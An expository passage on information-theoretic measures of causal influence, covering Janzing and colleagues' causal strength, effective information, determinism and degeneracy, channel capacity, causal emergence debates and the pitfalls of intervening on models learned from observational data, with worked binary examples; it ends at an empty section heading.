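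Conditional mutual information is thus a lower bound on causal strength if the graph is correct and Z contains exactly the other direct causes of Y. In the earlier record, where a hidden bit reached X one step before it reached Y, the transfer entropy from X to Y was 1 bit even though there was no arrow from X to Y.

An analyst can sometimes bound causal strength from below even when a common cause is hidden. In *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities*, Chaves, Luft and colleagues (2014) consider a drug trial in which Z is the treatment doctors assign, X is the treatment the patient actually takes, and Y is the response. Hidden factors U may affect both X and Y, but Z is independent of U and affects Y only through X. They show that C(X→Y) ≥ I(Y;Z), and an analyst can calculate I(Y;Z) from the trial records alone. The bound holds because Z can't provide more information about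 Y than X does once U is known, and knowing U can't reduce the information Z provides about Y, since Z and U are independent.

Chaves and colleagues also consider three variables, V₁, V₂ and V₃, where each hidden cause influences at most two of them and V₁ may affect V₂ directly. The strength of that arrow is at least I(V₁;V₂) + I(V₁;V₃) − H(V₁). If all three variables always equal the result of the same fair coin flip, the bound is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Someone who knows from the physics of the system that the arrow is weaker than this can reject the graph and conclude that a single hidden cause influences all three.

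### The exclusive-or of a coin and its copy

The theorem's added term matters most when the causes of Y are copies of each other. Let Z be a fair coin, let X copy Z, and let Y = X ⊕ Z. Y is always 0, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Setting X while leaving Z alone makes Y a fair coin for either value of X, so the information flow is 0. The flow with Z imposed is also 0, as shown in the previous section.

Cutting the arrow from X to Y sends the gate a new fair coin in place of X:

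| Z, X, Y | Arrow intact | Arrow cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each of the two original outcomes contributes ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = ½ bit, so the causal strength is 1 bit.

If X copies Z with an error rate ε, Y is 1 exactly when an error occurs. After the cut, Y is a fair coin whatever the error rate. The theorem then divides the strength as follows:

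| Error rate | Conditional mutual information | Added term | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |
| 0% | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Unlike the information flow with Z imposed, the causal strength is the same if X is the original coin and Z the noisy copy.

With perfect copying, positivity fails, so the record alone is not enough to establish the value of 1 bit, which comes from knowing that the gate is an exclusive-or. A gate that outputs 0 for every input would leave the same record, but its arrow from X would have a strength of 0.

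*On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects* (Wang and Wang, 2017) shows that no convention for filling in the missing probabilities solves this problem. Suppose X differs from Z one time in a million, and when they differ, Y is 1 with probability r. The causal strength is close to −log₂(1 − r/2), which is 0 for r = 0 and 1 bit for r = 1. Almost indistinguishable records can therefore give any causal strength between 0 and 1 bit.

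Wang and Wang also prove an impossibility theorem, which a simpler system illustrates. Let X and Z be fair coins that always match, and let Y equal their shared value. If Z is made slightly noisy, X becomes the best predictor of Y, and a reasonable measure should give the arrow from X to Y a strength of about 1 bit. If X is made slightly noisy instead, it adds nothing to the prediction once Z is known, and the strength should be 0. No measure can give both results, depend only on the observed distribution, and change continuously with it. Janzing and colleagues' measure avoids the contradiction by taking the mechanisms as known.

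### The five postulates

Janzing and colleagues justify their measure by showing that it satisfies five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows still satisfies the causal Markov condition.
- If the whole graph is one arrow from X to Y, its strength is the mutual information I(X;Y).
- The strength of an arrow into Y depends only on Y's mechanism and the joint distribution of Y's direct causes. They call this locality.
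- The strength of X→Y is at least the conditional mutual information of X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of that set. They call this heredity.

They don't require every reasonable measure to satisfy these postulates, and write that the right measure may depend on its purpose. For someone deciding which arrows can be removed from a graph, the postulates about the Markov condition and the lower bound are hard to reject, because both prevent an arrow from scoring zero when the observed dependence requires that arrow. The other three postulates are easier to dispute.

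Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, use a lottery to show that equating causal strength with mutual information assigns little strength to a cause that has a large effect but rarely occurs. Winning changes a person's spending greatly, but if the chance of winning is one in a million, the entropy of winning is about 0.00002 bits, and the strength of the arrow from winning to spending can't exceed that. Janzing and colleagues chose mutual information because they wanted to measure the influence of changes that often occur. A measure of potential influence, such as channel capacity, also counts rare inputs, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data.

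Janzing and colleagues defend locality by arguing that the influence of X on Y should not depend on how other variables produced X. Schamberg and colleagues see reasons to let it depend on this. In their example, a binary message passes from X to Z to Y, and each step flips it with a small probability. They attribute Y's value mainly to X if Z passes on what it received, and to Z if Z flips it. When the flip probability is 1%, their measure of Z's effect on Y is about 0.004 bits if Z passes the message on unchanged and 5.5 bits if Z flips it, while the strength of the arrow from Z to Y is a single average of 0.92 bits.

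Heredity conflicts with the usual idea of a total effect. Schamberg and colleagues discuss a standard example in which a contraceptive pill directly raises the risk of blood clots but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change anyone's overall risk. But under heredity, the set of arrows along both routes must have positive strength because its parts do. The strength of a set of arrows therefore measures how much they matter to how the system works, and analysts should not report it as the total effect of X on Y.

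### Cutting several arrows at once

Heredity also requires an independent draw for each open end. In the copied-coin example, if we cut both arrows into Y but feed their ends matching values, as X and Z have in the record, Y is still always 0. The two arrows together would then have zero strength, although each alone has 1 bit. An earlier measure by Ay and Krakauer draws the values jointly in this way. With independent draws, cutting both arrows gives 1 bit.

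Even so, the strengths of individual arrows don't always add up to their joint strength. In the copied-coin example, two arrows of 1 bit each have a joint strength of 1 bit. In an error-correcting code, the joint strength can exceed the sum. Suppose three bits copy a fair coin, and a decoder outputs their majority value. Cutting one arrow into the decoder changes nothing, because the other two bits still form a majority, so an analyst who tested the arrows one at a time would find that none of them mattered. Cutting two arrows gives a strength of 0.42 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit.

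A set of arrows can even have a smaller causal strength than one of its members. Janzing and colleagues credit Bastian Steudel with an example that uses the same exclusive-or with an unfair coin. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, cutting only the arrow from X to Y gives 0.47 bits, and cutting both arrows into Y gives 0.29 bits. Strengths can be relied on to add up only when the arrows have different targets. A fair coin with n perfect copies therefore has n bits of causal strength over its n arrows.

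### Estimating the strength from data

For two time series, Janzing and colleagues propose replacing transfer entropy with the strength of all the arrows from X's past into Y's next value. In the copying system with errors, this strength is 1 − h(ε), which equals the effect of setting X by a fair coin. They concede that the version without errors is "somewhat unfair" to transfer entropy, since the inverting system produces the same record.

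They also tried a linear version, in which each series equals the other's previous value multiplied by a coefficient just below one, plus a little Gaussian noise. As the noise shrinks, the causal strength grows without limit, while the transfer entropy stays near half a bit because adding X's past halves the variance of the prediction error for Y, however small that error already is.

To estimate the strength, an analyst first learns an equation for Y in terms of its causes and a noise term. The analyst then shuffles the recorded values of X and puts them through the equation, keeping the other causes and the noise in place, to produce a sample from the cut system. The final step is to estimate the relative entropy between this sample and a separate part of the record. In the linear experiments, the estimates had large errors when noise was very low, so the method is least reliable in the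 near-deterministic systems where it differs most from transfer entropy.

The Python library DoWhy includes a version of the measure. According to its documentation, PyWhy's *Direct Effect*, the result is in bits for a categorical target, but the default for a continuous target is the change in variance. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) proves that the relative-entropy version, measured in bits, does not change when each variable is transformed separately by a smooth, invertible function such as the logarithm. Such transformations can alter the change in variance.

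Gene-network researchers have adapted the measure to cases where they don't know an arrow's direction. *CSER*, a method for reconstructing such networks, averages the results of cutting A→B and B→A. The average is still at least the conditional mutual information, but it doesn't indicate a direction. It also combines cuts from two causal graphs that can't both be right.

### Particular values, paths and inherited information

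Causal strength averages over everything the source does. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) objects that this hides differences between realisations of a time series. Schamberg and colleagues respond to the same problem by measuring the effect of one value x at a time. Their measure is the relative entropy between Y's distribution when someone sets X to x and its distribution when X varies as usual. In the lottery, the effect of winning could then be as large as 20 bits. Averaging the measure over the values of X gives the information flow with nothing imposed, so the measure divides an existing quantity into parts.

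The measures have separate versions for direct and indirect effects. In the pill example, both can be large while the total effect is zero, since none of the measures can be negative. If X, Y and an intermediate variable Z are the only variables, causal strength is an average of the direct effects of X with Z held fixed, weighted by how often each pair of X and Z values occurs. Information flow with Z imposed averages the same effects, but weights the pairs as if X and Z were independent.

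Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, also intervene on arrows, but they send a chosen value along one path instead of a random one. In the pill example, they would send the value "took the pill" along the route through pregnancy, while the direct arrow carried whether the woman actually took it. They show that such effects can be calculated even when the path shares an intermediate variable with another path to the outcome, where the usual methods fail. They do this by giving the altered mechanisms fresh random inputs, so the result describes a population, not what would have happened to the same woman.

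Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, consider three trains, where a delay to train A delays B, which in turn delays C. Under locality, the strength of the arrow from B to C is the same whether B caused its own delay or inherited it from A. Their proposed measure, intrinsic causal contribution, counts only the delay that B adds.

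The corresponding intervention keeps B's mechanism. An experimenter observes A's delay, draws a new value for B's own random input, and sets B's delay to what its mechanism would produce from the two. This leaves the joint distribution of the delays unchanged. B's contribution is how much learning its random input reduces uncertainty about C, averaged over all orders of learning the random inputs. If B's delay is always an exact copy of A's, B contributes nothing.

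These contributions add up to the target's entropy, unlike arrow strengths. If Y is the exclusive-or of two independent fair coins, each arrow into Y has a strength of 1 bit, but each coin contributes half a bit to Y's entropy of 1 bit.

A drawback of intrinsic contribution is that it depends on more than interventional probabilities. Let X and N be independent fair coins. If Y = X ⊕ N, X contributes half a bit to Y, and if Y = N, X contributes nothing. Yet the joint distribution of X and Y is the same in both systems, and setting X leaves Y a fair coin in both. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues defend the difference with an example from encryption. If X is a message and N a secret key, the ciphertext Y looks random to anyone without the key, but the message still contributed to it.

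## Effective information: imposing every state equally often

Effective information gives every possible state of the source the same frequency. The source is usually the state of the whole system, and the target is the whole state one step later. Causal strength uses the frequencies of the source's values in the undisturbed system, and so does information flow unless the analyst imposes other frequencies. With those undisturbed frequencies, both measures are 0 if the source never varies, even if setting it to another value would change the target.

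### Procedure and formula

Suppose a system has n possible states. An experimenter can measure its effective information as follows:

1. Choose one of the n states at random, each with probability 1/n, and set the whole system to it.
2. Let the system take one step by its own mechanism, and record the state it reaches.
3. Repeat until every state has been the starting point many times.
4. Calculate the mutual information between the starting states and the states that followed.

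Someone who knows the transition matrix can skip the experiment. Let T(v, w) be the probability that state v leads to state w. Imposing v with probability 1/n makes the pair (v, w) occur with probability T(v, w)/n, so the next state is w with probability

M(w) = (1/n) Σ T(v, w), with the sum over all starting states v.

M(w) is the average of column w in the matrix. Putting these probabilities into the formula for mutual information gives

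EI = (1/n) Σ T(v, w) log₂ [ T(v, w) / M(w) ], with the sum over all v and w.

*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* uses the same formula when the source or the target is only part of a system.

The smallest useful example has two states, A and B. When the system is in A, it always stays there, and when it is in B, it moves to A or stays in B with equal probability.

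| Present state | Next state A | Next state B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average of the column | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Row A contributes log₂(1 / ¾) = 0.415 bits. Row B contributes ½ log₂(½ / ¾) + ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = 0.208 bits. The effective information is the average of the two, 0.311 bits.

If nobody intervenes, the system eventually moves to A and never leaves. From then on, the record is one state repeated, and the mutual information between successive states is 0 bits. An analyst who saw only this part of the record could not calculate the effective information, because it contains no transitions from B.

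### From groups of neurons to whole systems

*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) credits effective information to Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns, who used random perturbations to measure more than statistical dependence. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) applies the measure to two groups of neurons. The calculation replaces each neuron in the first group with an independent source of noise, so that all the group's firing patterns are equally likely, and takes the mutual information between these patterns and the second group's responses. Because the noise sources don't respond to the second group, any information the two groups share must come from the first group's effect on the second.

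Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, extended the measure to a whole system's step from one state to the next, and wrote the random perturbation with Pearl's do-operator. They wanted to compare detailed and coarse descriptions of the same system, and called it causal emergence when the coarse description has more effective information. Comolatti and Hoel report that other authors later reinvented effective information as "causal specificity", without referring to the earlier work.

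The do-operator in the definition requires the transition matrix to hold for imposed states. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, point out that current theories of causal emergence start from transition probabilities and not from causal graphs. Probabilities estimated from observation may not hold for imposed states. In the earlier record where a hidden bit reaches X one step before it reaches Y, all four states of X and Y occur, and Y's next value always equals X's present one. A matrix estimated from that record gives 1 bit of effective information from X to Y, although setting X has no effect on Y. The same requirement applies when researchers calculate effective information from a model that a neural network has learned from records.

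### Determinism and degeneracy

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the next state minus the average uncertainty that remains once the starting state is known. Adding and subtracting log₂ n, the largest possible uncertainty about n states, splits effective information into two parts:

EI = [ log₂ n − average entropy of a row ] − [ log₂ n − entropy of the average row ].

The first bracket is the determinism of the system and the second is its degeneracy, both in bits, as in *Emergence as the conversion of information*. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi divide each by log₂ n to obtain coefficients between 0 and 1, which gives

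EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

The determinism coefficient is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to come next, whatever the current state. The degeneracy coefficient is 0 if imposing all starting states equally often makes all next states equally common, and 1 if every starting state leads to the same next state.

| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
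|---|---|---|---|
| States A and B | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.311 bits |
| OR gate and AND gate | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 bits |
| Two parts that copy each other | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two parts that each invert themselves | 1 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Two parts that always become 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two parts that toss fair coins | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

The OR and AND gates lose half a bit because the states 10 and 01 both lead to 10. The last two systems have no effective information because one always goes to the same state and the other goes to a completely random one.

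Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi use two gates that copy each other as their example of a causally perfect system, because each state has exactly one cause and one effect. The inverting system has the same 2 bits of effective information, even though neither of its parts affects the other. The effective information of a whole system therefore doesn't indicate whether its parts interact. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* makes this point with a state-by-state version of the measure, in which a system of two unconnected couples has 4 bits, the sum of each couple's 2 bits. To distinguish copying from inverting, an analyst has to calculate the effective information from X alone to the next value of Y, which is 1 bit for copying and 0 for inverting.

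Determinism and degeneracy do not measure noise and convergence independently, because noise can also raise degeneracy. In the system with states A and B, if B always stayed in B, determinism would be 1 and degeneracy 0. Making B's next state a coin toss lowers determinism to 0.5 and raises degeneracy to 0.189, because the system then goes to A more often than to B. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi describe degeneracy as convergence that is not due to noise, which is true of a system that tosses fair coins, where the noise spreads evenly over all states, but not of this one.

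They also give each state its own value. The effect information of a state measures how far its row lies from the average row, so it is 0.415 bits for A and 0.208 bits for B. Cause information concerns the previous state instead. If the system is now in B, it must have been in B, so the cause information of B is 1 bit. If it is now in A, it was in A with probability ⅔, so the cause information of A is only 0.082 bits. Weighting these by ¼ and ¾ gives 0.311 bits again, since mutual information is symmetric. The probability of ⅔ holds only because the experimenter imposed A and B equally often. In a system left alone for a long time, a state A has almost certainly come from A.

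The factor log₂ n allows a large, noisy system to have more effective information than a small, perfect one. Comparisons between systems of different sizes therefore often use only the difference between the coefficients, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi call effectiveness. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) removes the size factor when comparing descriptions of one system, because the factor makes the result depend on the number of states in each.

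### How often to impose each state

A transition matrix specifies what follows each state, but not how often to impose each state. Comolatti and Hoel call the chosen frequencies the "intervention distribution". This term is easily confused with "interventional distribution", which describes how the system responds to an intervention.

For the system with states A and B, let b be the share of trials that start in B. The next state is then B with probability b/2. The next state is certain after a start in A and has 1 bit of uncertainty after a start in B, so the average uncertainty given the starting state is b bits. The mutual information is therefore h(b/2) − b, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

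| Share of trials that start in B | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 0% (the system left alone) | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0.035 bits |
| 10% | 0.186 bits |
| 40% (the maximum) | 0.322 bits |
| 50% (effective information) | 0.311 bits |
| 90% | 0.093 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

The mechanism is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the experimenter's choice.

### The observed frequencies

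One option is to impose each state as often as it occurs without intervention. Janzing and colleagues distinguish potential influence from factual influence, which is the extent to which changes that often occur in the source affect the target. Measuring factual influence requires the observed frequencies. In a system that has settled in A, no changes occur, so its factual influence is correctly 0 bits.

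Imposing every state equally often also has a practical drawback. *Measuring Integrated Information*, a comparison of measures derived from Tononi's theory, notes that measures based on a hypothetical past in which every state was equally likely apply in practice only to discrete systems whose next state depends only on the present one. Measures based on a system's spontaneous behaviour cover many more systems, and analysts can estimate them from ordinary recordings as long as the statistics don't change over time.

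Comolatti and Hoel object that a system that comes to rest in one state has no causation under the observed frequencies, and neither does a ring of copying gates that all hold the same value. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, adds that the mutual information in such a ring depends entirely on how varied its starting state is, even though each gate determines the next whatever that state is. This objection is decisive if the aim is to describe the mechanism, but weaker if the aim is to learn which influences account for the changes in a particular record.

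Comolatti and Hoel also argue that intervening loses its advantage over observing when the imposed states have the same frequencies as the observed ones. This holds for the state of a whole system with no hidden causes, because each row of the matrix is then the same for observed and imposed states, but it doesn't hold for a part of a system. For example, suppose X and Y both copy a fair coin. An experimenter who sets X to 0 and 1 equally often matches the observed frequencies of X, but the mutual information between X and Y still drops from 1 bit to 0 because X no longer depends on the coin.

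### Equal frequencies

Comolatti and Hoel give three advantages of imposing all states equally often. It accounts for what would happen in states the system never visits. Like randomisation in a trial, it removes the influence of common causes. It is also the most informative set of interventions, in the sense that it puts the most entropy into the system.

The first two advantages are not specific to equal frequencies. Any distribution that includes every state covers the unvisited ones, and any random choice made independently of the system removes common causes. The third advantage holds only for the input. In the system with states A and B, starting 40% of trials in B gives the input less entropy than starting 50% there, but more information reaches the next state. The better argument for equal frequencies is that they weight every row of the matrix equally, so two mechanisms with the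 same number of states are tested in the same way.

Imposing every state equally often can understate how much control a system allows. Suppose a lock has 1,000 combinations and only one opens it. If someone tries every combination equally often, the mutual information between the combination and whether the lock opens is 0.011 bits. An owner who knows the combination can open the lock or leave it shut at will, which is 1 bit of control. The low value fairly describes the prospects of a thief who doesn't know the combination, but it doesn't show that the dials hardly affect the lock.

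Comolatti and Hoel raise a related problem. A plant dies because a friend forgot to water it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. Giving all possible interventions equal weight therefore makes her as much a cause of its death as the friend. They answer that equal weighting makes sense only once the modeller has limited the model to relevant possibilities, such as the states of a set of connected logic gates. The modeller then makes part of the choice earlier, when deciding which states to include.

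They also describe imposing only states close to the actual one. If three binary parts are in state 001 and the experimenter may change at most one of them, the states to impose are 001, 101, 011 and 000, each a quarter of the time. This excludes far-fetched alternatives, but someone still has to decide how close the states must be.

For a continuous quantity, "equally often" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. If an experimenter makes square plates with sides of up to 1 metre, half of them have an area below 0.25 square metres when every side length is equally common, but only a quarter do when every area is equally common. *Causal Geometry* (2020) extends effective information to continuous systems and ties it to the interventions an experimenter can perform or model. Effective information then describes how well a system's behaviour matches those abilities, so a better-equipped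 experimenter can obtain a different value from the same system.

### Channel capacity and empowerment

Communication engineers treat a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs as a channel. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can produce. For the system with states A and B, this means finding the b that maximises h(b/2) − b. At the maximum, a small increase in b adds as much to the first term as it takes away through the second. With q = b/2, the condition is

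½ log₂ [ (1 − q) / q ] = 1,

so (1 − q)/q = 4, q = 1/5 and b = 2/5. The capacity is h(1/5) − 2/5 = 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.322 bits. Starting in B slightly less than half the time works better because B's next state is unpredictable.

Capacity is what Janzing and colleagues mean by potential influence, the strongest dependence anyone could produce through the mechanism. It is never less than effective information and can be much greater. In the two-state system, they differ by about 0.01 bits. For the lock, capacity is 1 bit, which the owner reaches by entering the right combination half the time and a wrong one otherwise.

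If the mechanism is deterministic, capacity is the logarithm of the number of states that can follow. The OR and AND gates can reach three states in one step, so their capacity is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, compared with 1.5 bits of effective information. An experimenter can achieve this capacity by imposing 00, 10 and 11 a third of the time each and never imposing 01. A high capacity therefore means that some states lead to distinguishable results, but it may not reflect what every state does.

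Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to their consequences. An agent that can only put the system in A or in B has an empowerment of 0.322 bits over the next state. LuValle and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns possible control, which an agent may never use or may use to its own disadvantage.

Like capacity, effective information includes rare inputs whose effects may not appear in a record. Once the two-state system has settled in A, calculating either quantity requires putting the system back in B or knowing its mechanism.

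### Dividing one state into two

Equal frequencies also depend on how finely someone has divided the states. Suppose that an observer finds two versions of state B, B₁ and B₂, which behave identically. Each leads to A half the time and to B₁ or B₂ a quarter of the time. Imposing all three states equally often means starting two thirds of the trials in some version of B, and the effective information is

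h(1/3) − 2/3 = 0.252 bits.

Treating B₁ and B₂ as one state raises the effective information to 0.311 bits, even though it made no difference which of the two the system was in. The capacity is 0.322 bits in both descriptions.

Erik Hoel and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagree about this. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, holds that the frequency of a merged state should be the sum of the frequencies of the states that went into it. In the example, the merged B would keep its frequency of two thirds, and the value would stay at 0.252 bits. When frequencies are chosen this way, the data processing inequality guarantees that merging states never increases mutual information. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that the criticism seemed to reflect a misunderstanding of the theory.

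In a fuller defence from 2025, Hoel argues that scientists have to be able to choose interventions at one level of description without weighting them by the details of a lower one. Otherwise, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would involve weighting by the number of atoms in each. The example is convincing about practice, since experimenters test a switch by moving it up and down, not by sampling arrangements of atoms. But choosing interventions separately at each level means that the two values come from different experiments. The whole increase from 0.252 to 0.311 bits arises because the second experimenter starts in B less often.

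In a further criticism, *Causal Emergence* (2022) argues that Hoel's account leads to ambiguous interventions, and traces the account's problems to its averaging steps and its use of equal frequencies. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi define setting a system to a merged state as setting it to each of the underlying states equally often and averaging the results. Suppose the mechanism is deterministic, with B₁ always leading to A and B₂ always staying in B₂. Averaging adds randomness, giving the same matrix as before, in which B leads to A half the time. But an experimenter who sets the system to B by setting it to B₁ will get A every time.

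Hoel concedes that his original theory needed equal frequencies to detect causal emergence, and that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on such an assumption. He still recommends equal frequencies in his revised version, which leaves out the size factor and compares how much determinism and degeneracy change between descriptions. He reports that a coarser description can still score higher when both descriptions use the observed frequencies. Comolatti and Hoel found cases of causal emergence under observed, equal and local frequencies with all of the more than a dozen measures they examined.

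These results answer the objection that causal emergence is merely a product of equal frequencies, but the value for any one system still depends on the frequencies chosen. With equal frequencies, the determinism and degeneracy of the two-state system are 0.5 and 0.189. With the frequencies of the settled system, both are 1, so their difference is 0. Anyone who reports such a value as the strength of an effect still has to state how often each state was imposed.

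### When the choice doesn't matter

For the state of a whole system, every choice that includes all the states agrees on whether the effect is zero. If w(v) is the share of trials that start in state v, the mutual information is

Σ w(v) D(row v ‖ average row),

where the average row uses the same weights and D is relative entropy. No term can be negative, and a term is zero only if w(v) is zero or row v equals the average. If every w(v) is positive, the sum is therefore zero only when all the rows are identical, in which case the next state doesn't depend on the present one at all. In the two-state system, even a 1% share of starts in B gives a positive value. Only the choices that leave out A or B altogether give zero.

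Capacity is also zero if all the rows are identical, and if they differ it is positive, because it is at least as large as effective information. An experimenter who only needs to know whether the present state affects the next can therefore use any convenient frequencies, as long as there are enough trials from each state. But the choice of frequencies can change both the size of the effect and which of two systems has the larger one.

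### The effect of one part

The guarantee fails for a single part because its effect can depend on the states of the other parts. For example, let Y be the exclusive-or of X and Z, and let a fair coin set X while Z varies independently.

| How often Z is 1 | Effect of X on Y |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

If Z is fair, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X, so the effect is zero. If Z is 1 nine times in ten, Y is usually the opposite of X, and the effect is 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. In every row the gate is the same and X takes both its values equally often, so whether the effect is zero depends only on the frequencies of Z.

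LuValle and colleagues warn about the same mechanism, with fair noise in place of Z. If an experimenter could run the system twice with identical noise and flip X in one run, the outputs would always differ. Yet the mutual information between X and the output is 0 when the noise is unknown. Counting changed outputs and measuring information in bits can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same part.

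*Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* adopts the convention that inputs from outside the part under study are noise, and averages over them with equal frequencies. This fixes the value, but for an exclusive-or it fixes it at zero. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* deals with the missing bit by measuring the sources together as well:

synergy = EI(X and Z → Y) − EI(X → Y) − EI(Z → Y).

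With equal frequencies this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. The paper's causal graphs have an ordinary arrow wherever a single source has positive effective information, and a link joining several sources wherever there is synergy. The exclusive-or has a joint link but no arrows, so an analyst who looked only at the arrows would miss both inputs. If Z is 1 nine times in ten, the same subtraction gives 1 − 0.531 − 0 = 0.469 bits. The division of the effect between X alone and the pair therefore also depends on the frequencies.

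Equal frequencies have an advantage when someone studies parts. If every combination of values is equally common, the parts are independent of one another, so any information that X shares with Y must come from an effect of X. Other frequencies can lose this property. Suppose that Y copies Z and ignores X, and that an experimenter imposes only the states in which X and Z match. X then shares 1 bit with Y without affecting it, because the experimenter has become a common cause of X and Z. The observed frequencies, or those that achieve capacity, can create the same false bit if they make the parts depend on one another. To avoid it, the experimenter must set the parts independently, but doesn't have to use each part's values equally often.

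An experimenter can test whether X can ever affect Y by holding the other parts at each combination of values in turn and varying X each time. With the exclusive-or, X has an effect of 1 bit whether Z is held at 0 or 1. Each additional binary part doubles the number of combinations, so with 20 other parts this takes more than a million tests.

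## Interventions carried out inside a model learned from observations

Calculating effective information requires either putting a system into every possible state or knowing its transition matrix. For a city's air or a human brain, researchers can rarely do the first and don't know the second. Many of them therefore estimate a model from recordings and intervene on the model. *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain* lists perturbing the model as one of two usual ways to analyse models fitted to neural recordings. The procedure has four steps:

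1. Record the system for a long time without disturbing it.
2. Fit a model, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each next state for any present state.
3. Set the model's present state, or one variable in it, to a chosen value and let the model run.
4. Compare the results for different chosen values, for example by calculating the mutual information between the imposed states and the model's next states.

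Steps 3 and 4 don't involve the real system. Their result applies to it only if observing a state and imposing it lead to the same next-state probabilities,

P(Vₜ₊₁ = w | Vₜ = v) = P(Vₜ₊₁ = w | do(Vₜ = v)),

for every imposed state v, and if the model gives those probabilities correctly.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) derives conditions for a similar equality in robotics, where the intervention replaces a robot's action and the model also receives the recorded history as input. Given that history, no hidden variable may influence both the action and the outcome, and every action of interest must sometimes occur. A block's unknown mass does not violate the first condition if the robot's controller chose each push from the recorded history alone. If the controller also used unrecorded readings from a weight sensor, it would tend to push heavy blocks harder, and the equality would fail.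 An engineer can check the first condition against what is known about the controller's inputs, but it is much harder to defend in a system that nobody controls, where hidden causes may influence any variable.

### A perfect forecast from a hidden driver

In the earlier record, where a hidden bit reaches X one step before Y, a model fitted to X and Y alone learns that Y copies X. It gives an effective information of 1 bit from X to Y, as does a transition matrix estimated from the same record, but the correct value is 0.

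Testing the model on new recordings would not reveal the mistake, because the model predicts Y without error. The imposed states have the same frequencies as the recorded ones, so the calculation reproduces the observed mutual information between X's present value and Y's next one. Setting the real X would break its link with the hidden bit, but setting X inside the model can't do this because the model has no hidden bit.

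### States that the record does not contain

An obvious remedy is to record the hidden bit and refit the model. Let Z be the earlier bit that Y is about to receive. In the record, Z always equals X's present value, so many rules for Y fit perfectly. They differ only in what happens when X and Z disagree:

| Rule for Y's next value | Effect of X alone | Effect of Z alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
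| Copy X | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Copy Z (the true rule) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0.311 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.189 bits |
| Shared value if they match, otherwise a fair coin toss | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits | 0.123 bits |

Imposing X and Z independently makes them disagree in half the trials. In those trials the model extrapolates, and its results depend on its form and training. For example, a logistic regression that gives both inputs equal weight would approach the last rule. Recording the hidden variable therefore replaces a definite wrong answer with one that the data don't determine.

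*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) measures such errors in simulated tests of material damage under changing climates. Models fitted to observational data had a mean error of 3.6% in climates like those they were trained on, so tests in those climates alone would not have revealed how poorly they performed in a hot and humid one. There, the mean error was 16.9% and the largest 41.5%, and the worst model underestimated the final damage by a factor of 2.4. Models fitted to interventional data stayed within 3.2% in both kinds of climate.

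### Good statistics and poor responses

A learned model can respond wrongly to an intervention even when the data include every variable. Chibbaro and colleagues trained a neural network on up to a million samples from the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. To measure a response, they slightly changed one variable, ran the model with and without the change, and averaged the difference over many starting points. The network reproduced the shape of the system's trajectories and how each variable correlates with its own past. But where the equations multiply variables together, its responses were at best qualitatively right. A second method, which chose terms from a list that included the correct ones, recovered the equations almost exactly, and its responses matched those of the true system.

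Unrecorded variables make it harder for a learned model to predict the effects of interventions. Falasca (2025), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, used a simplified climate system with three variables. A neural model trained on all three reproduced how both the mean and the variance respond to a small push. Falasca also trained models on only the slow variable in a version with one slow variable and two fast ones. A model with noise of constant size failed to reproduce the response of the variance. Letting the noise depend on the state improved the predicted response, but it still died away too slowly, even though the model now matched the undisturbed distribution well. The unrecorded variables had left memory effects in the slow one. Averaging the data over ten time steps reduced these effects and brought the predicted response close to the true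 one.

### Dividing an effect among its sources

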